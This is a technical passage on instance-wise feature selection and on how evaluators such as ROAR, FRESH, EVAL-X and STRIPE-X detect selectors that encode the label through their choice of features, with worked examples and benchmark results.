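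With 10,000 cases, INVASE already had a false discovery rate of zero on all three datasets without a switch, and it found every relevant feature on two of them. Two replications got very similar results. *Toward Causal-Aware RL* (2022) reports that INVASE selected 100 per cent of the relevant features and no irrelevant ones on Syn1 to Syn3, and Oosterhuis and colleagues found that it selected 100 per cent of the relevant features on Syn2 and 95 per cent on Syn3.

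Joint training thus does not always produce a code, even where a code would score better. On Syn2, INVASE learned to select the four relevant features rather than use a one-feature lookup table. However, the same mask suits every case in these datasets, so they do not test whether a selector can choose the right features for each case. A random forest, which ranks features once for the whole dataset, also found all the relevant features on Syn1 to Syn3.

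### Correlated features

Real measurements are rarely independent. Ellinson and colleagues repeated the test with the same correlation between every pair of the eleven features, raising it from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. The table gives the detection rate for X11, averaged over Syn4 to Syn6, at some of these steps:

| Correlation | INVASE | L2X | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.7% | 57.7% | 17.9% |
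| 0.1 | 5.9% | 55.7% | 15.6% |
| 0.2 | 72.0% | 57.8% | 19.6% |
| 0.3 | 56.1% | 54.7% | 28.5% |
| 0.5 | 78.8% | 57.1% | 33.9% |
| 0.7 | 68.8% | 55.4% | 67.5% |
| 0.9 | 84.4% | 55.5% | 87.5% |

INVASE's rate fell from 54.7 to 5.9 per cent at a correlation of 0.1, but was back up to 72 per cent at 0.2. Each figure averages one run on each of the three datasets, and Ellinson and colleagues warn that some variability is to be expected. The drop at 0.1 is therefore probably due to chance variation between runs rather than to the slight correlation.

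For three runs to average 5.9 per cent, none of them can have shown X11, the switch, in more than 17.7 per cent of cases. Hiding the switch almost completely is therefore a result that training can reach in practice, not only a theoretical optimum. A developer who trained INVASE once could get a model that shows the switch in most cases or one that almost never does.

INVASE's rate tends to rise at higher correlations, but this is weak evidence that the problem goes away, because LIME's rate rose even more and LIME has no jointly trained selector. When all the features are strongly correlated, X11 carries information about all the others, so a method may pick it for reasons unrelated to its role as a switch.

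### Synthetic labels on real inputs

Ellinson and colleagues also kept real inputs and replaced only the labels. They applied the six benchmark rules to the records of 30,000 credit card customers, using age as X11. The customers' bills and payments in consecutive months are highly correlated.

Without a switch, INVASE again did almost perfectly, with true positive rates of 100, 100 and 98 per cent and no false discoveries. With age as the switch, these rates were 58, 80 and 73 per cent, and around 30 per cent of the features it selected were irrelevant. Leaving out age cannot fully explain these results, because under the Syn4 rule a selector that missed only age would still find at least two thirds of the relevant features. INVASE must have missed others as well, perhaps because one month's bill can stand in for another's.

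Such substitution can make the score unfairly low. If two bills are nearly identical, a mask that selects the wrong one still gives fairly good evidence for the label, but it counts as one miss and one false discovery. A low score is therefore a weaker sign of co-adaptation when the inputs are correlated than when they are independent.

A second test used census data on 20,640 neighbourhoods in California. Longitude determined which of three formulas produced the label, so the switch had three ranges instead of two. INVASE had a median true positive rate of 84 per cent and a false discovery rate of 17 per cent over ten runs. L2X found 52 per cent of the relevant features, and nearly half of the features it selected were irrelevant.

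### When accuracy and selection disagree

Developers usually choose the penalty λ by trying several values and keeping the one that predicts best. With planted features, they can check whether that value also gives the best masks. Ellinson and colleagues found that it did not for INVASE. They used λ = 0.1, the value from the original INVASE experiments, and the values that predicted best, 0.45 and 0.95, would have given worse selections.

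Adding 89 columns of noise to the benchmark, for a total of 100 features, made the effect larger. Ordinary tuning led to λ = 1.2, but λ = 0.6 gave the best selections. On Syn1, the median F1 was 0 with λ = 1.2 and 100 per cent with λ = 0.6. On Syn4 it rose from 53 to 63 per cent, and on Syn6 there was almost no difference. Identifying the better value required the list of relevant features.

A model can also select the right features and still predict poorly, so low accuracy does not prove that the selected features are poor. On the credit data with the Syn1 rule, INVASE selected exactly the right features, but its area under the ROC curve (the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) was only 0.601. REAL-X selected features less well but scored 0.641.

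Jiang and colleagues turned the comparison into a test for co-adaptation. They generated three datasets of 200 cases with 100 features each, far fewer cases and more features than in the usual benchmark, to resemble biomedical tables. X11 is again a switch, and the two branches share at least one feature besides it. (They call these datasets Syn1 to Syn3, although the rules differ from those above.) The test works as follows:

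1. Train ten methods on each dataset and measure the F1 of their selections and their balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies in the two classes.
2. Rank the methods by F1 and, separately, by balanced accuracy, with 1 as the best rank.
3. Subtract the accuracy rank from the F1 rank. A positive difference means that a method predicts better than its selections would suggest, which Jiang and colleagues treat as a sign of co-adaptation.

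LSPIN, a jointly trained model for small biomedical tables, ranked first in accuracy on the first dataset but sixth in feature selection. According to Jiang and colleagues, it overfits the data without identifying the informative features. INVASE ranked one place higher in selection than in accuracy on that dataset, but six and five places lower on the other two.

The idea is sensible, and it doesn't require agreement on how high an F1 score should be. But the differences behind these ranks are so small that another set of runs could easily produce a different order. LSPIN's balanced accuracy was 59.0 per cent, where guessing gives 50, and the method in fourth place had 57.1. The standard deviations across runs were between 6 and 10 points. No method had an F1 above 0.29 on any of the datasets.

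A positive difference does not always indicate co-adaptation either. The random forest scored +3 on the first dataset, with the same rounded F1 as LSPIN (0.15), but it has no selector for a predictor to adapt to. L2X scored −3 and passed, despite its record elsewhere. A method can also pass by predicting badly. REAL-X had the largest negative difference on that dataset, −7, partly because its balanced accuracy of 47.5 per cent was the lowest of the ten. A large difference is a reason to inspect a model's masks, but the size of the difference should not decide whether its selector and predictor have co-adapted.

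### What a pass leaves open

A model can reliably select the switch feature, X11, and still encode the label. TabNet almost always selected X11 but leaked the label in the experiment with five pairs of features. It also detected X11 partly because it selected many features, and on Syn4, 29.5 per cent of the features in its masks were irrelevant. A high detection rate is better evidence that a model can identify the switch when its false discovery rate is low.

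Each measure can miss a failure that another reveals. A one-feature code may include X11, but it misses most of the relevant features and so has a low true positive rate. A model that omits only the switch has a good false discovery rate but a poor detection rate. A developer who reports all the measures, and compares them with the results for random masks of the same size, is unlikely to overlook either failure on planted data.

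Passing a test on planted data is mainly evidence about the training method. The model that the hospital would use has different weights, because it learned from different records and labels. It also receives 200 measurements instead of eleven, so many more masks could carry a code. The planted rule may also make the test too easy. *Hypernetworks for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2026) points out that such benchmarks favour instance-wise selectors, because the best predictor is essentially the same function whichever subset it receives. Real outcomes may depend slightly on many features, in which case there is no short list of relevant features to find.

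A failure is easier to interpret. If a method leaves out a planted switch when the data follow a clear rule and examples are plentiful, there is little reason to trust it to reveal switches that nobody knows about.

For the hospital model, a more convincing test would keep the real measurements but generate the labels from a rule in which troponin determines which other values matter. The developers would use the same penalty as for the real task and train several times, because results vary so much between runs. They should also count detections separately for normal and abnormal troponin, since a model that hides only the normal results would score perfectly on the abnormal ones.

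Ellinson and colleagues also trained INVASE to predict which credit card customers actually defaulted. The model's area under the ROC curve was 0.771, but the test cannot show whether its masks were correct, because the features those defaults depended on are unknown.

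## Checking selections with an independently trained evaluator

On real data, developers cannot compare a mask with the correct mask, but they can measure how well the values it keeps predict the label. They need a predictor to do this, and the result depends heavily on how they train it.

### The model's own predictor, or one trained on full inputs

High accuracy from the predictor trained with the selector is not evidence against co-adaptation, because that accuracy can come from a code, as the one-pixel result showed. Measuring it is only the easiest check to run.

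Another check uses an ordinary model trained on complete inputs. Developers blank out everything the selector did not keep and count how often the model still gives the right answer. Chen and colleagues evaluated L2X similarly, by giving the original film-review model only ten words of each review. Such a model has not learned the selector's code, but it was not trained on inputs with blanks either, so a low score may be due to the blanks rather than a poor selection.

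Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, with a constant value. Accuracy fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent, but reached 63.53 per cent when they trained new networks on photographs altered in the same way. About 63 of the 76 lost points therefore came from unfamiliar inputs rather than missing information.

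The same effect can make a bad selection look good. Hooker and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which only four of 16 features were related to the label, and added noise that all 16 shared. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first, and removed them from the top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the useless features had been important. The linear model had probably used them to subtract the shared noise from the other four. A retrained model can do that with the four alone, and its accuracy stayed the same until they started removing the useful features.

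A model can also be designed to behave differently on masked inputs. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed this for two common scores in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. Comprehensiveness is the fall in a model's confidence when the selected words are removed, and sufficiency is the change in confidence when only those words remain. The researchers added a classifier that recognises whether a text is a whole review, only the selected words, or a review with those words removed. Whole reviews go to the original model. The system reports full confidence in the label for the selected words alone and zero confidence for a review without them.

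When attention weights chose the words, adding the classifier raised comprehensiveness on film reviews from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing any prediction or explanation on a whole review. The two scores can total at most 1. Randomly chosen words totalled 0.77 with the added classifier, while LIME, the best real method, totalled 0.37 without it. The experiment shows that a model's behaviour on whole texts does little to constrain its behaviour on fragments, though few developers would add such a classifier on purpose.

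### Retraining, and what ROAR and FRESH retrain on

Training a new predictor on masked inputs may not fix the problem, because if the masks come from the selector, the new predictor can learn the code just as the old one did. In L2X's one-pixel images, the position of the pixel still indicates the digit, so a new network trained on them should also reach about 96 per cent accuracy.

Two procedures come up often in this context, and later papers disagree about what they do. ROAR, which stands for "remove and retrain", is the method that Hooker and colleagues introduced:

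1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with an existing importance method.
2. Replace the most important ones, for example the top 50 per cent, with the average value of their colour channel.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat the training five times and average the results.

ROAR retrains on the features left after the selected ones are removed, and a larger drop in accuracy indicates a better ranking. Hooker and colleagues also tried the reverse, "keep and retrain" (KAR), which keeps the most important pixels and replaces the others. KAR barely distinguished between importance methods, which is unsurprising if a random tenth of the pixels is enough for 63.53 per cent accuracy.

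In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020) present FRESH, a method for building text models rather than testing them. They first train a model on whole texts and use its attention or gradients to score each word's importance. A simple rule, such as keeping the top 20 per cent of words, turns the scores into a rationale. They then train and test a second classifier on the rationales alone. On film reviews, with 30 per cent of the words kept, the second classifier's F1 score was 0.94, against 0.95 for a model given the full reviews.

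Jethani and colleagues describe ROAR as training and testing on the selected features, but that procedure is KAR. Puli and colleagues correctly write that ROAR predicts from the unselected features, but they say the same of FRESH, whose classifier receives only the selected text.

The two directions miss different failures. A classifier retrained on the selected features can relearn a code. In FRESH, the second classifier sends no feedback to the model that scores the words, so training does not push the two towards a code. However, if a code did exist, the classifier's accuracy could not reveal it.

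Retraining on the remaining features, as ROAR does, works well against the one-pixel code. Removing one uninformative pixel from each digit should hardly reduce accuracy, so the selection gets a bad score. But the method can fail to detect that a selection omits a feature that determines which other feature predicts the label. In an example from Puli and colleagues, a, b and c are independent coin flips. The label equals a in 90 per cent of cases when c is 1, and b in 90 per cent of cases when c is 0. The selector shows only a when c is 1 and only b when c is 0. The remaining features are then b and c in the first case and a and c in the second, and neither pair helps to predict the label. A retrained model can do no better than chance, so the selection gets the best possible ROAR score despite omitting c.

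Puli and colleagues found the same on real pictures of cats and dogs, where a colour determined which of two pictures supplied the label. The selections with and without the colour both had a ROAR score of 0.69, the loss of a model that guesses between two equally likely labels. ROAR also has problems unrelated to codes. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR scores have a persistent bias related to how blurry an importance map is.

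### Training on masks that reveal nothing

A better predictor for this purpose would know how to handle blanks but would never have had a chance to learn the code. Jethani and colleagues propose one called EVAL-X:

1. For each training case, flip a fair coin for every feature. Keep the feature on heads and replace it with the filler on tails.
2. Train a network, the evaluator, to predict the true label from the result. Flip new coins each time a case comes up, and continue until the loss stops improving.
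3. Run the finished selector on test cases and hide every feature it did not keep.
4. Give these masked cases to the evaluator and compare its accuracy with that of the model's own predictor.

In the notation used for the joint objective, the evaluator's training maximises

E [ log q_eval(y | m(x, r)) ]

where r is the mask from the coin flips. There is no penalty, since there is no selector to train. The important difference is that r does not depend on x or y.

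The selector in the example shows a patient's height for pneumonia and hair colour for a cold. During the evaluator's training, height is visible for about half of the patients with each illness. Whether height is visible therefore doesn't help with the diagnosis, and the evaluator can learn only what the height itself indicates, which is almost nothing. If it later receives a record with only a height, it should output roughly the overall share of pneumonia patients.

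Jethani and colleagues prove the general case. With D features, all 2^D masks are equally likely, so the objective is an unweighted average over the possible sets of features R. Each term is the mean of log q_eval(y | x_R) over the whole population, not just over the cases for which some selector would choose R. This mean is highest when q_eval equals the true distribution p(y | x_R), which defines the goal of instance-wise selection. An ideal evaluator therefore outputs this distribution for any set of features it receives. It can use the mask to identify the set, but not to infer the label.

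Because the selector plays no part in this training, developers can train the evaluator beforehand and use it to compare several models.

### Scores on digits and chest X-rays

Jethani and colleagues scored the three joint models on MNIST digits and on chest X-rays:

| Model | Digits, own predictor | Digits, evaluator | X-rays, own predictor | X-rays, evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% | 75.0% | 54.0% |
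| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% | at least 73.0% | 52.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% | 74.3% | 51.7% |

L2X ranks first on the digits when scored by the models' own predictors, but last when scored by the evaluator. The evaluator does not give every method a low score, since it classified 86.7 per cent of the digits correctly using the selections of REAL-X, whose predictor does not learn from the selector's masks.

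The X-ray task was to distinguish patients with cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, from patients with normal images. Almost exactly half of the 5,600 X-rays showed the condition, so guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time. A network given whole images was right 78.0 per cent of the time. With only 300 test images, each evaluator score has a standard error of about three points, so none of the three scores is clearly better than guessing, and the differences between them are not meaningful.

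Doctors diagnose cardiomegaly by comparing the width of the heart with the width of the chest, so a useful selection would mark the edges of both. Jethani and colleagues report that the joint models left out many of these pixels. They also asked two radiologists to rank the selections of four models, including REAL-X, on 50 X-rays. The average rank was 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X, where 4 is the worst.

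For text, people can take the evaluator's place, because they have not learned the code either. Jain and colleagues had three people label each of 100 film reviews from the selected words alone:

| Source of the words | Correct, unbroken passages | Correct, scattered words |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 84% | 65% |
| Jointly trained model of Lei and colleagues | 88% | 84% |
| FRESH | 92% | 87% |

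People did much better with the joint model's scattered words than with random words, so the selected words contained evidence. Its unbroken passages were only slightly better than random ones, and on 100 reviews a difference of four points could easily be chance. The high score for random passages also shows that a good result needs a baseline, since 88 per cent is unimpressive if almost any third of a film review reveals the verdict.

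### How to read a drop

If both networks were perfect, a gap between them could arise only if the selector's choice of values encoded information about the label. The model's own predictor would output the probability of the label given the kept values and the fact that the selector chose them, while the evaluator would output the probability given the values alone. Real networks also make errors, which can widen or narrow the gap.

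For L2X on digits, the cause is clearly the one-pixel code. The cause is less clear for INVASE, which kept a similar set of pixels for every digit. If the set had been identical each time, the mask could not have carried a code, and the whole 43-point drop would have come from an evaluator that was bad at using those pixels. The masks varied somewhat, so the drop probably has both causes. A developer could find out more by applying INVASE's most common mask to all images and training an ordinary classifier on the result. If that classifier came close to 93 per cent, the evaluator would account for most of the drop.

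A small drop is no proof of a good selection. Jethani and colleagues also ran their evaluator on the artificial datasets with a known switch, X11. The table gives the evaluator's accuracy minus that of the model's own predictor, in percentage points:

| Model | Syn4 | Syn5 | Syn6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| INVASE | −4.5 | −2.2 | −1.8 |
| BASE-X | −2.5 | −2.4 | −1.9 |
| L2X | +1.3 | −0.4 | +0.2 |

On Syn4, L2X left out the switch in about three quarters of cases, but the evaluator was slightly more accurate than L2X's own predictor. Hsia and colleagues count a drop of 10 per cent as a sign of encoding. By that standard, all three models would pass on all three datasets.

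Accuracy can miss the omission of a switch feature. In the earlier Syn4 example with a negative X11, the true probability was 12 per cent, but an ideal evaluator that receives only X1 and X2 would output 34 per cent. Both probabilities are below one half, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same, but the expected log-likelihood falls from about −0.37 to −0.50. Developers who suspect a missing switch should therefore compare log-likelihoods as well, especially if, like the doctor, they care about the probability and not just the class.

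### One network for every subset

The proof that the evaluator is reliable assumes that training reaches the optimum for every possible set of features. Eleven features have 2,048 subsets, so with 10,000 cases, each subset comes up about five times per pass through the data. The hospital's 200 measurements have about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ subsets, most of which will never occur in training.

The subsets that do occur are also much larger than the selected ones. A random mask keeps about 100 of the 200 measurements, and the chance that it keeps three or fewer is less than one in 10⁵⁴. An evaluator trained this way will never have received a record with only troponin, creatinine and lactate. Random masks on MNIST keep about 392 of the 784 pixels, so the evaluator had not seen inputs like L2X's single pixels. The same objection applies to models trained on full inputs, but it is weaker here because the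 evaluator has learned to work with many blanks.

To measure the error, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate model for each of the 2,048 subsets of the artificial data and used them in place of the evaluator. A model that always receives the same features cannot learn a code. The table gives the area under the ROC curve on Syn4, where the gaps were largest:

| Selections from | Own predictor | Evaluator | Separate models |
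|---|---|---|---|
| INVASE | 0.803 | 0.740 | 0.767 |
| BASE-X | 0.799 | 0.762 | 0.773 |
| L2X | 0.752 | 0.742 | 0.759 |
| REAL-X | 0.782 | 0.774 | 0.798 |

The evaluator's scores were too low in every case, though by at most 0.005 on Syn5 and Syn6. Jethani and colleagues conclude that the differences are small and the pattern across methods stays the same. This is broadly right, but on Syn4 L2X scored just above INVASE with the evaluator and below it with the separate models. INVASE's apparent drop also shrank from 0.063 to 0.036 with the separate models, so more than 40 per cent of it was evaluator error. This was an easy case, with few features and every subset well represented in training.

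Developers can reduce the mismatch by changing the random masks. The argument for EVAL-X requires only that the masks are independent of the cases and that the relevant masks occur often enough, so the probability need not be one half. In their experiments, Puli and colleagues describe training the evaluator on masks drawn at random from those the selector could produce. The hospital could collect the masks its selector chose for all patients, then assign them to patients at random. Each mask would have a realistic size but would no longer be linked to the patient's outcome.

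It is also practical to train separate models for a few frequent masks. If the selector often chooses troponin, creatinine and lactate, the hospital can train an ordinary model on these three values for all patients, then test it on the patients for whom the selector chose them. If this model predicts much less accurately than the original 30 per cent estimate, that would suggest the estimate relied on more than the three values.

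One easily checked sign of a bad evaluator is that, on average, it scores selections above the full input. A true probability based on a few features cannot, on average, predict better than one based on all of them. Puli and colleagues point to an experiment on photographs of the retina in which an evaluator scored short selections above the full image, which they attribute to estimation error.

### Selections that pass although they come from the label

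An evaluator's errors can also raise a bad selection's score. Puli and colleagues construct an example with two noise features and an evaluator that outputs 1 when it receives only the first and 0 when it receives only the second. A selector that shows the first for label 1 and the second for label 0 gets a perfect score. An existing selector is unlikely to match such errors by accident, but someone with access to the evaluator can search for them.

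Hsia and colleagues' method takes the label that a classifier predicted from a whole film review, then searches the review for a single word that makes the evaluator output the same label. When the method has access to the evaluator, the evaluator's accuracy on these words exactly matches the classifier's accuracy. They also tried it without access, choosing words by a majority vote of four copies of the evaluator trained with different random seeds. The real evaluator's accuracy was then 84.0 per cent, against 89.0 per cent for the classifier. Separately trained evaluators therefore react similarly to many words, so a selector trained against one of them, as in REAL-X, may also score well on another even when the words it selects are poor evidence for the label.

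Their other method does not use an evaluator at all:

1. Count how often each word occurs in positive and in negative training reviews.
2. Let the classifier read a whole new review and predict its label.
3. Show the words from that review that are most typical of the predicted label compared with the other one.

A predictor with the list of typical words can recover the predicted label every time, so its accuracy equals that of the classifier, 92.5 per cent. The evaluator's accuracy depends on how many words it receives:

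| Words shown | Evaluator accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5% |
| 5 | 77.6% |
| 10 | 83.7% |
| 20 | 89.4% |
| 50 | 91.7% |
| 100 | 92.4% |

Ten-word selections narrowly pass the 10 per cent cut-off. The standard deviation across five evaluators was 5.4 points, so the selections would probably have failed with some of them. Selections of one or five words clearly fail.

Hsia and colleagues regard these selections as codes, because the method uses nothing from the classifier except its predicted label. They conclude that the evaluator fails at the task it was built for. But the method picks words that are much more common in reviews with that label, not arbitrary tokens like commas or full stops. Somebody who had never heard of the method could make a good guess at the label from ten of these words. The evaluator's score of 83.7 per cent therefore mostly reflects real evidence about the label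 in the selected words.

The selections still partly encode the predicted label. A long review usually contains both praise and criticism, so the method can often find ten fitting words for either label. When it chooses the positive ones, the choice reveals the classifier's prediction, which the words alone do not. The 8.8-point gap between the evaluator and the model is a rough measure of this extra information. Under a fixed cut-off, a gap of that size counts as zero. Puli and colleagues later proved that a selection with the highest possible evaluator score cannot encode, but these selections score below that maximum.

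A selection can be good evidence for the label and still explain the prediction badly. Puli and colleagues describe a review whose author had a terrible day and found the film not great. A selector may use "not great" to determine that the review is negative, then select "terrible", which describes the day, because that word is more strongly associated with negative reviews. The evaluator will give this selection a high score, since most reviews that contain "terrible" are negative.

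The hospital's selector could do something similar with lab values. After predicting from the whole record that a patient is at high risk, it could show the three most alarming values and leave out the reassuring ones. The evaluator would also predict high risk, because such values usually indicate it. The doctor would see real evidence, but only the part that supports the model's answer.

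## A definition of encoding, and a measure built on it

A high evaluator score means the selected values are good evidence for the label, but the selector may still pass on additional information about the label through its choice of which values to select. Checking for this directly requires an exact definition, and Puli and colleagues give one that does not depend on how the selector was trained.

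### The value and the fact that it was selected

In the previous section's example with three coin flips, the coin in use is a when c is 1 and b when c is 0. The label y matches that coin in 90 per cent of cases, and the selector shows only that coin.

Suppose the screen shows a = 1. Among all cases with a = 1, the label is 1 in 70 per cent, because it is 1 in 90 per cent of the half where c is 1 and in 50 per cent of the half where c is 0 and a has no influence. But the selector shows a only when c is 1, so among the cases where the screen shows a = 1, the label is 1 in 90 per cent. The extra 20 percentage points come from the selector's choice to show a, which reveals that c is 1.

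In general, an explanation combines two facts: the selector chose the set S, and the features in S have the values x_S. Let E_S be 1 if the selector chooses exactly S for a case and 0 otherwise. Then

p(y | explanation) = p(y | x_S, E_S = 1)

A selector encodes if, for explanations that occur with positive probability, y and E_S are dependent given x_S. If the selector does not encode, the right-hand side equals p(y | x_S), and a reader who ignores how the features were chosen loses no information about y.

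Puli and colleagues prove that a selector encodes exactly when two conditions hold together for some of its selections:

- The kept values do not settle whether the selector would choose S.
- Given those values, the label has different probabilities depending on whether the selector chooses S.

Both conditions hold in the coin example. Someone who knows only that a is 1 cannot tell whether the selector would show a. When a is 1, the label is 1 in 90 per cent of cases if the selector shows a and in 50 per cent if it does not. If the selector shows c together with the coin in use, it no longer encodes, because anyone who knows that a and c are both 1 can work out which two coins it shows.

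The definition also covers the punctuation codes in text models, where a full stop predicts the label only because the selector kept it. It does not cover every case of interlocking, because a selector that always keeps the worse of two sentences does not encode. A model can therefore pass this test even if its selector and predictor have co-adapted.

Earlier in 2024, Oosterhuis and colleagues defined label leakage by nearly the same condition, that knowing the selector's choice changes the label's probability. They also rule out feature leakage, which the definition of encoding allows. Suppose a fourth coin d is unrelated to the label, and the selector shows a when d is 1 and b when d is 0. The choice reveals d, which is feature leakage, but the selector does not encode because d gives no information about the label.

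Puli and colleagues describe explanations without encoding as "what you see is what you get", because they reveal every informative input that the selector relied on. This is true of the selector that uses d, but it does not guarantee that hidden inputs cannot affect the prediction. If a is 1 and b is 0, flipping d changes which coin is displayed and moves the predicted probability from 70 to 30 per cent. Their definition is enough for a doctor who wants to know whether the displayed values can be trusted as evidence, but a doctor who wants to know whether an error elsewhere in the record could change the estimate needs the stricter condition.

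### Three ways to encode

Puli and colleagues show that their definition covers three kinds of encoding that earlier papers had described only informally. With two irrelevant coins, d and e, added to the example, they look like this:

- Position-based encoding: the selector shows d when label 1 is more likely and e when label 0 is. This is the code with height and hair colour.
- Prediction-based encoding: the selector works out the more likely label and shows the single feature whose value best supports it, as with "terrible" in the review of a film that was merely not great.
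- Marginal encoding: the selector shows the coin in use and hides the switch c.

In this example, a prediction-based selector shows a coin that matches the likely label. If a and b differ, the coin it shows must be the one in use. If they agree, the selector may show the coin that has no influence on the case, and nobody could tell from the screen.

The evaluator cannot use the selector's choice, so it gives the shown coin's value a probability of 70 per cent. When the selector shows the coin in use, the label matches that value in 90 per cent of cases. The mean log-likelihood, in nats (units based on the natural logarithm), is therefore

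0.9 · ln 0.7 + 0.1 · ln 0.3 ≈ −0.44

The other scores follow in the same way, for a perfect evaluator:

| What the selector shows | Encodes | Evaluator score |
|---|---|---|
| c and the coin in use | no | −0.33 |
| The coin in use | yes | −0.44 |
| A coin that matches the likely label | yes | −0.44 |
| Always a | no | −0.61 |
| Always c | no | −0.69 |
| d for label 1, e for label 0 | yes | −0.69 |

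The selection of two coins without encoding has the best score. But if the user allows only one feature, the selector that hides the switch scores clearly higher than the others. Without encoding, no one-coin selection can score above −0.61, because the label's probability can then depend only on that coin's value.

A penalty on the number of features has the same effect as a limit. Adding c to the coin in use raises the evaluator's score by about 0.12. If the penalty per feature is more than that but less than 0.25, the best selection leaves out the switch, even though the evaluator has never learned any code.

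### What a good score can rule out

Puli and colleagues define two standards for an evaluation method. A method weakly detects encoding if none of the selections that achieve the best possible score encode. It strongly detects encoding if every selection that doesn't encode scores higher than every selection that does.

ROAR fails even the weak standard, because it gives the best possible score to the selector that hides c. Puli and colleagues prove the same for FRESH, assuming that it predicts from the unselected features. FRESH actually predicts from the selected features, but the conclusion still holds. A classifier given only the coin in use learns that the label matches it in 90 per cent of cases, and it scores −0.33, the same as with the whole record.

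EVAL-X, the evaluator trained on random masks, passes the weak standard. Its score cannot exceed that of the full record, here −0.33. The shortfall equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between p(y | x) and p(y | x_S), so it disappears only if the two distributions agree in practically every case. That agreement is the goal of instance-wise selection from the first section. Once the kept values predict the label as well as the full record does, the selector's choice adds no information about the label, because the selector's only input is the record.

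EVAL-X fails the strong standard. In the table, hiding the switch encodes and always showing a does not, yet hiding the switch scores higher (−0.44 versus −0.61). The weak standard is thus of limited use to a developer who wants short explanations, because a limit on length often makes the best possible score unattainable, and lower scores can come from selections that encode or from ones that don't.

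The proof for EVAL-X also requires log-likelihood. If a developer measures accuracy instead, the evaluator in the coin example predicts that the label equals the displayed coin and is right in 90 per cent of cases, the same as with the full record. In simulations by Puli and colleagues, several encoding selections also matched the best possible accuracy and area under the ROC curve.

### Measuring the extra information

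To meet the strong standard, Puli and colleagues measure encoding separately and subtract it from the evaluator's score. Their measure, ENCODE-METER, is

average over explanations of I(E_S ; y | x_S)

I is the mutual information between the selector's choice and the label, among cases that share the kept values. It is zero exactly when the selector does not encode.

For the selector that shows the coin in use, suppose again that a is 1. The entropy of the label is 0.61 nats. It falls to 0.33 nats if we learn that the selector would show a, and rises to 0.69 nats if we learn that it would not. Each case occurs half the time, so the average is 0.51 nats, and the selector's choice provides 0.10 nats, or about 0.15 bits, of information about the label. By symmetry, the figure is the same for every other explanation.

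The combined score is called STRIPE-X, short for "strongly information-penalized evaluator":

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α · ENCODE-METER

Puli and colleagues prove that for any selection that encodes and any that does not, a large enough weight α ranks them correctly. The proof compares both with −H(y), the score of someone who ignores the record and always predicts the overall frequencies of the labels:

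1. Without encoding, the evaluator's score equals −H(y) plus the information that the explanation contains about the label. It is therefore at least −H(y), and there is no penalty.
2. With encoding, the evaluator's score is at most that of the full record, which exceeds −H(y) by I(y; x), the information that the record contains about the label.
3. ENCODE-METER is positive for the encoding selection. If α is larger than I(y; x) divided by ENCODE-METER, the penalty exceeds I(y; x) and pushes the total below −H(y).

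In the coin example, I(y; x) is 0.37 nats, so any α above about 3.6 is enough for the selector that hides the switch. Puli and colleagues use α = 20 in all their experiments. With exact calculation, this gives:

| What the selector shows | ENCODE-METER (nats) | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|
| The coin in use | 0.10 | −2.48 |
| A coin that matches the likely label (a if both do) | 0.22 | −4.91 |
| d for label 1, e for label 0 | 0.37 | −8.05 |

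All three fall well below −0.69, which is −H(y) for two equally common labels. The evaluator scores of the selections without encoding stay at −0.33, −0.61 and −0.69.

With this threshold, developers can test a selection without comparing it to another. If the estimates are correct, any selection that scores below −H(y) encodes, whatever the value of α.

### Why no fixed weight is always enough

A score above the threshold proves less, because the α needed depends on the selection. Suppose the record also contains 100 irrelevant measurements. The selector shows the coin in use plus one of these measurements, chosen according to some other irrelevant feature. It hides the switch as completely as before, but now spreads its choices over 200 masks. Among cases with the same kept values, it chooses any given mask only once in 200, so each E_S is nearly always 0 and can carry little information.

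ENCODE-METER falls from 0.10 to about 0.0006 nats. At α = 20, STRIPE-X is −0.45, above the −0.61 for always showing a. α would have to be over 400 to push this selection below −0.69. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which lets α depend on the selection, but it means that STRIPE-X with a fixed α is not a strong detector. This seems likely to matter in practice, because choosing three of 200 measurements allows more than a million masks, and an ordinary selector may well use thousands of them.

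A simpler measure that avoids this dilution is the gap in log-likelihood between the evaluator and a predictor trained on the selector's own masks. It is the drop from the previous section, measured in log-likelihood instead of accuracy. The predictor can learn the 90 per cent and score −0.33, while the evaluator scores −0.44. The gap of 0.12 nats stays the same when the selector adds irrelevant measurements. With perfect networks, the gap is zero exactly when the selector does not encode, so the proof would also work with the gap in place of ENCODE-METER. However, the predictor has to learn the code, and a badly trained one would make the gap too small.

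The strong standard's ranking is also debatable. It places "always c", which gives the reader no information about the label, above a selection that shows the coin in use. A doctor might reasonably prefer the relevant image without troponin to a lab value that is always selected but useless. Developers can keep both pieces of information by reporting the evaluator's score and ENCODE-METER separately.

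### Estimating both parts

On real data, neither p(y | x_S) nor the distribution of the selector's choices is known. Puli and colleagues estimate them with two networks:

1. Train an evaluator on randomly masked inputs.
2. Run the selector on every case and record the mask it chooses.
3. Train a classifier to predict the recorded mask from the values of a given set of features. It also receives either the label or a blank in the label's place.
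4. For each test case, draw labels from the evaluator, given the kept values. Measure how far each label shifts the classifier's probability for the mask that the selector chose, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
5. Average these shifts to get ENCODE-METER, multiply by α and subtract the result from the evaluator's score.

In the coin example, a classifier given a = 1 puts the probability that the selector shows a at 50 per cent. If the classifier is also given the label, this probability rises to 64 per cent when the label is 1 and falls to 17 per cent when it is 0. The label therefore helps to predict the selector's choice, which the definition does not allow.

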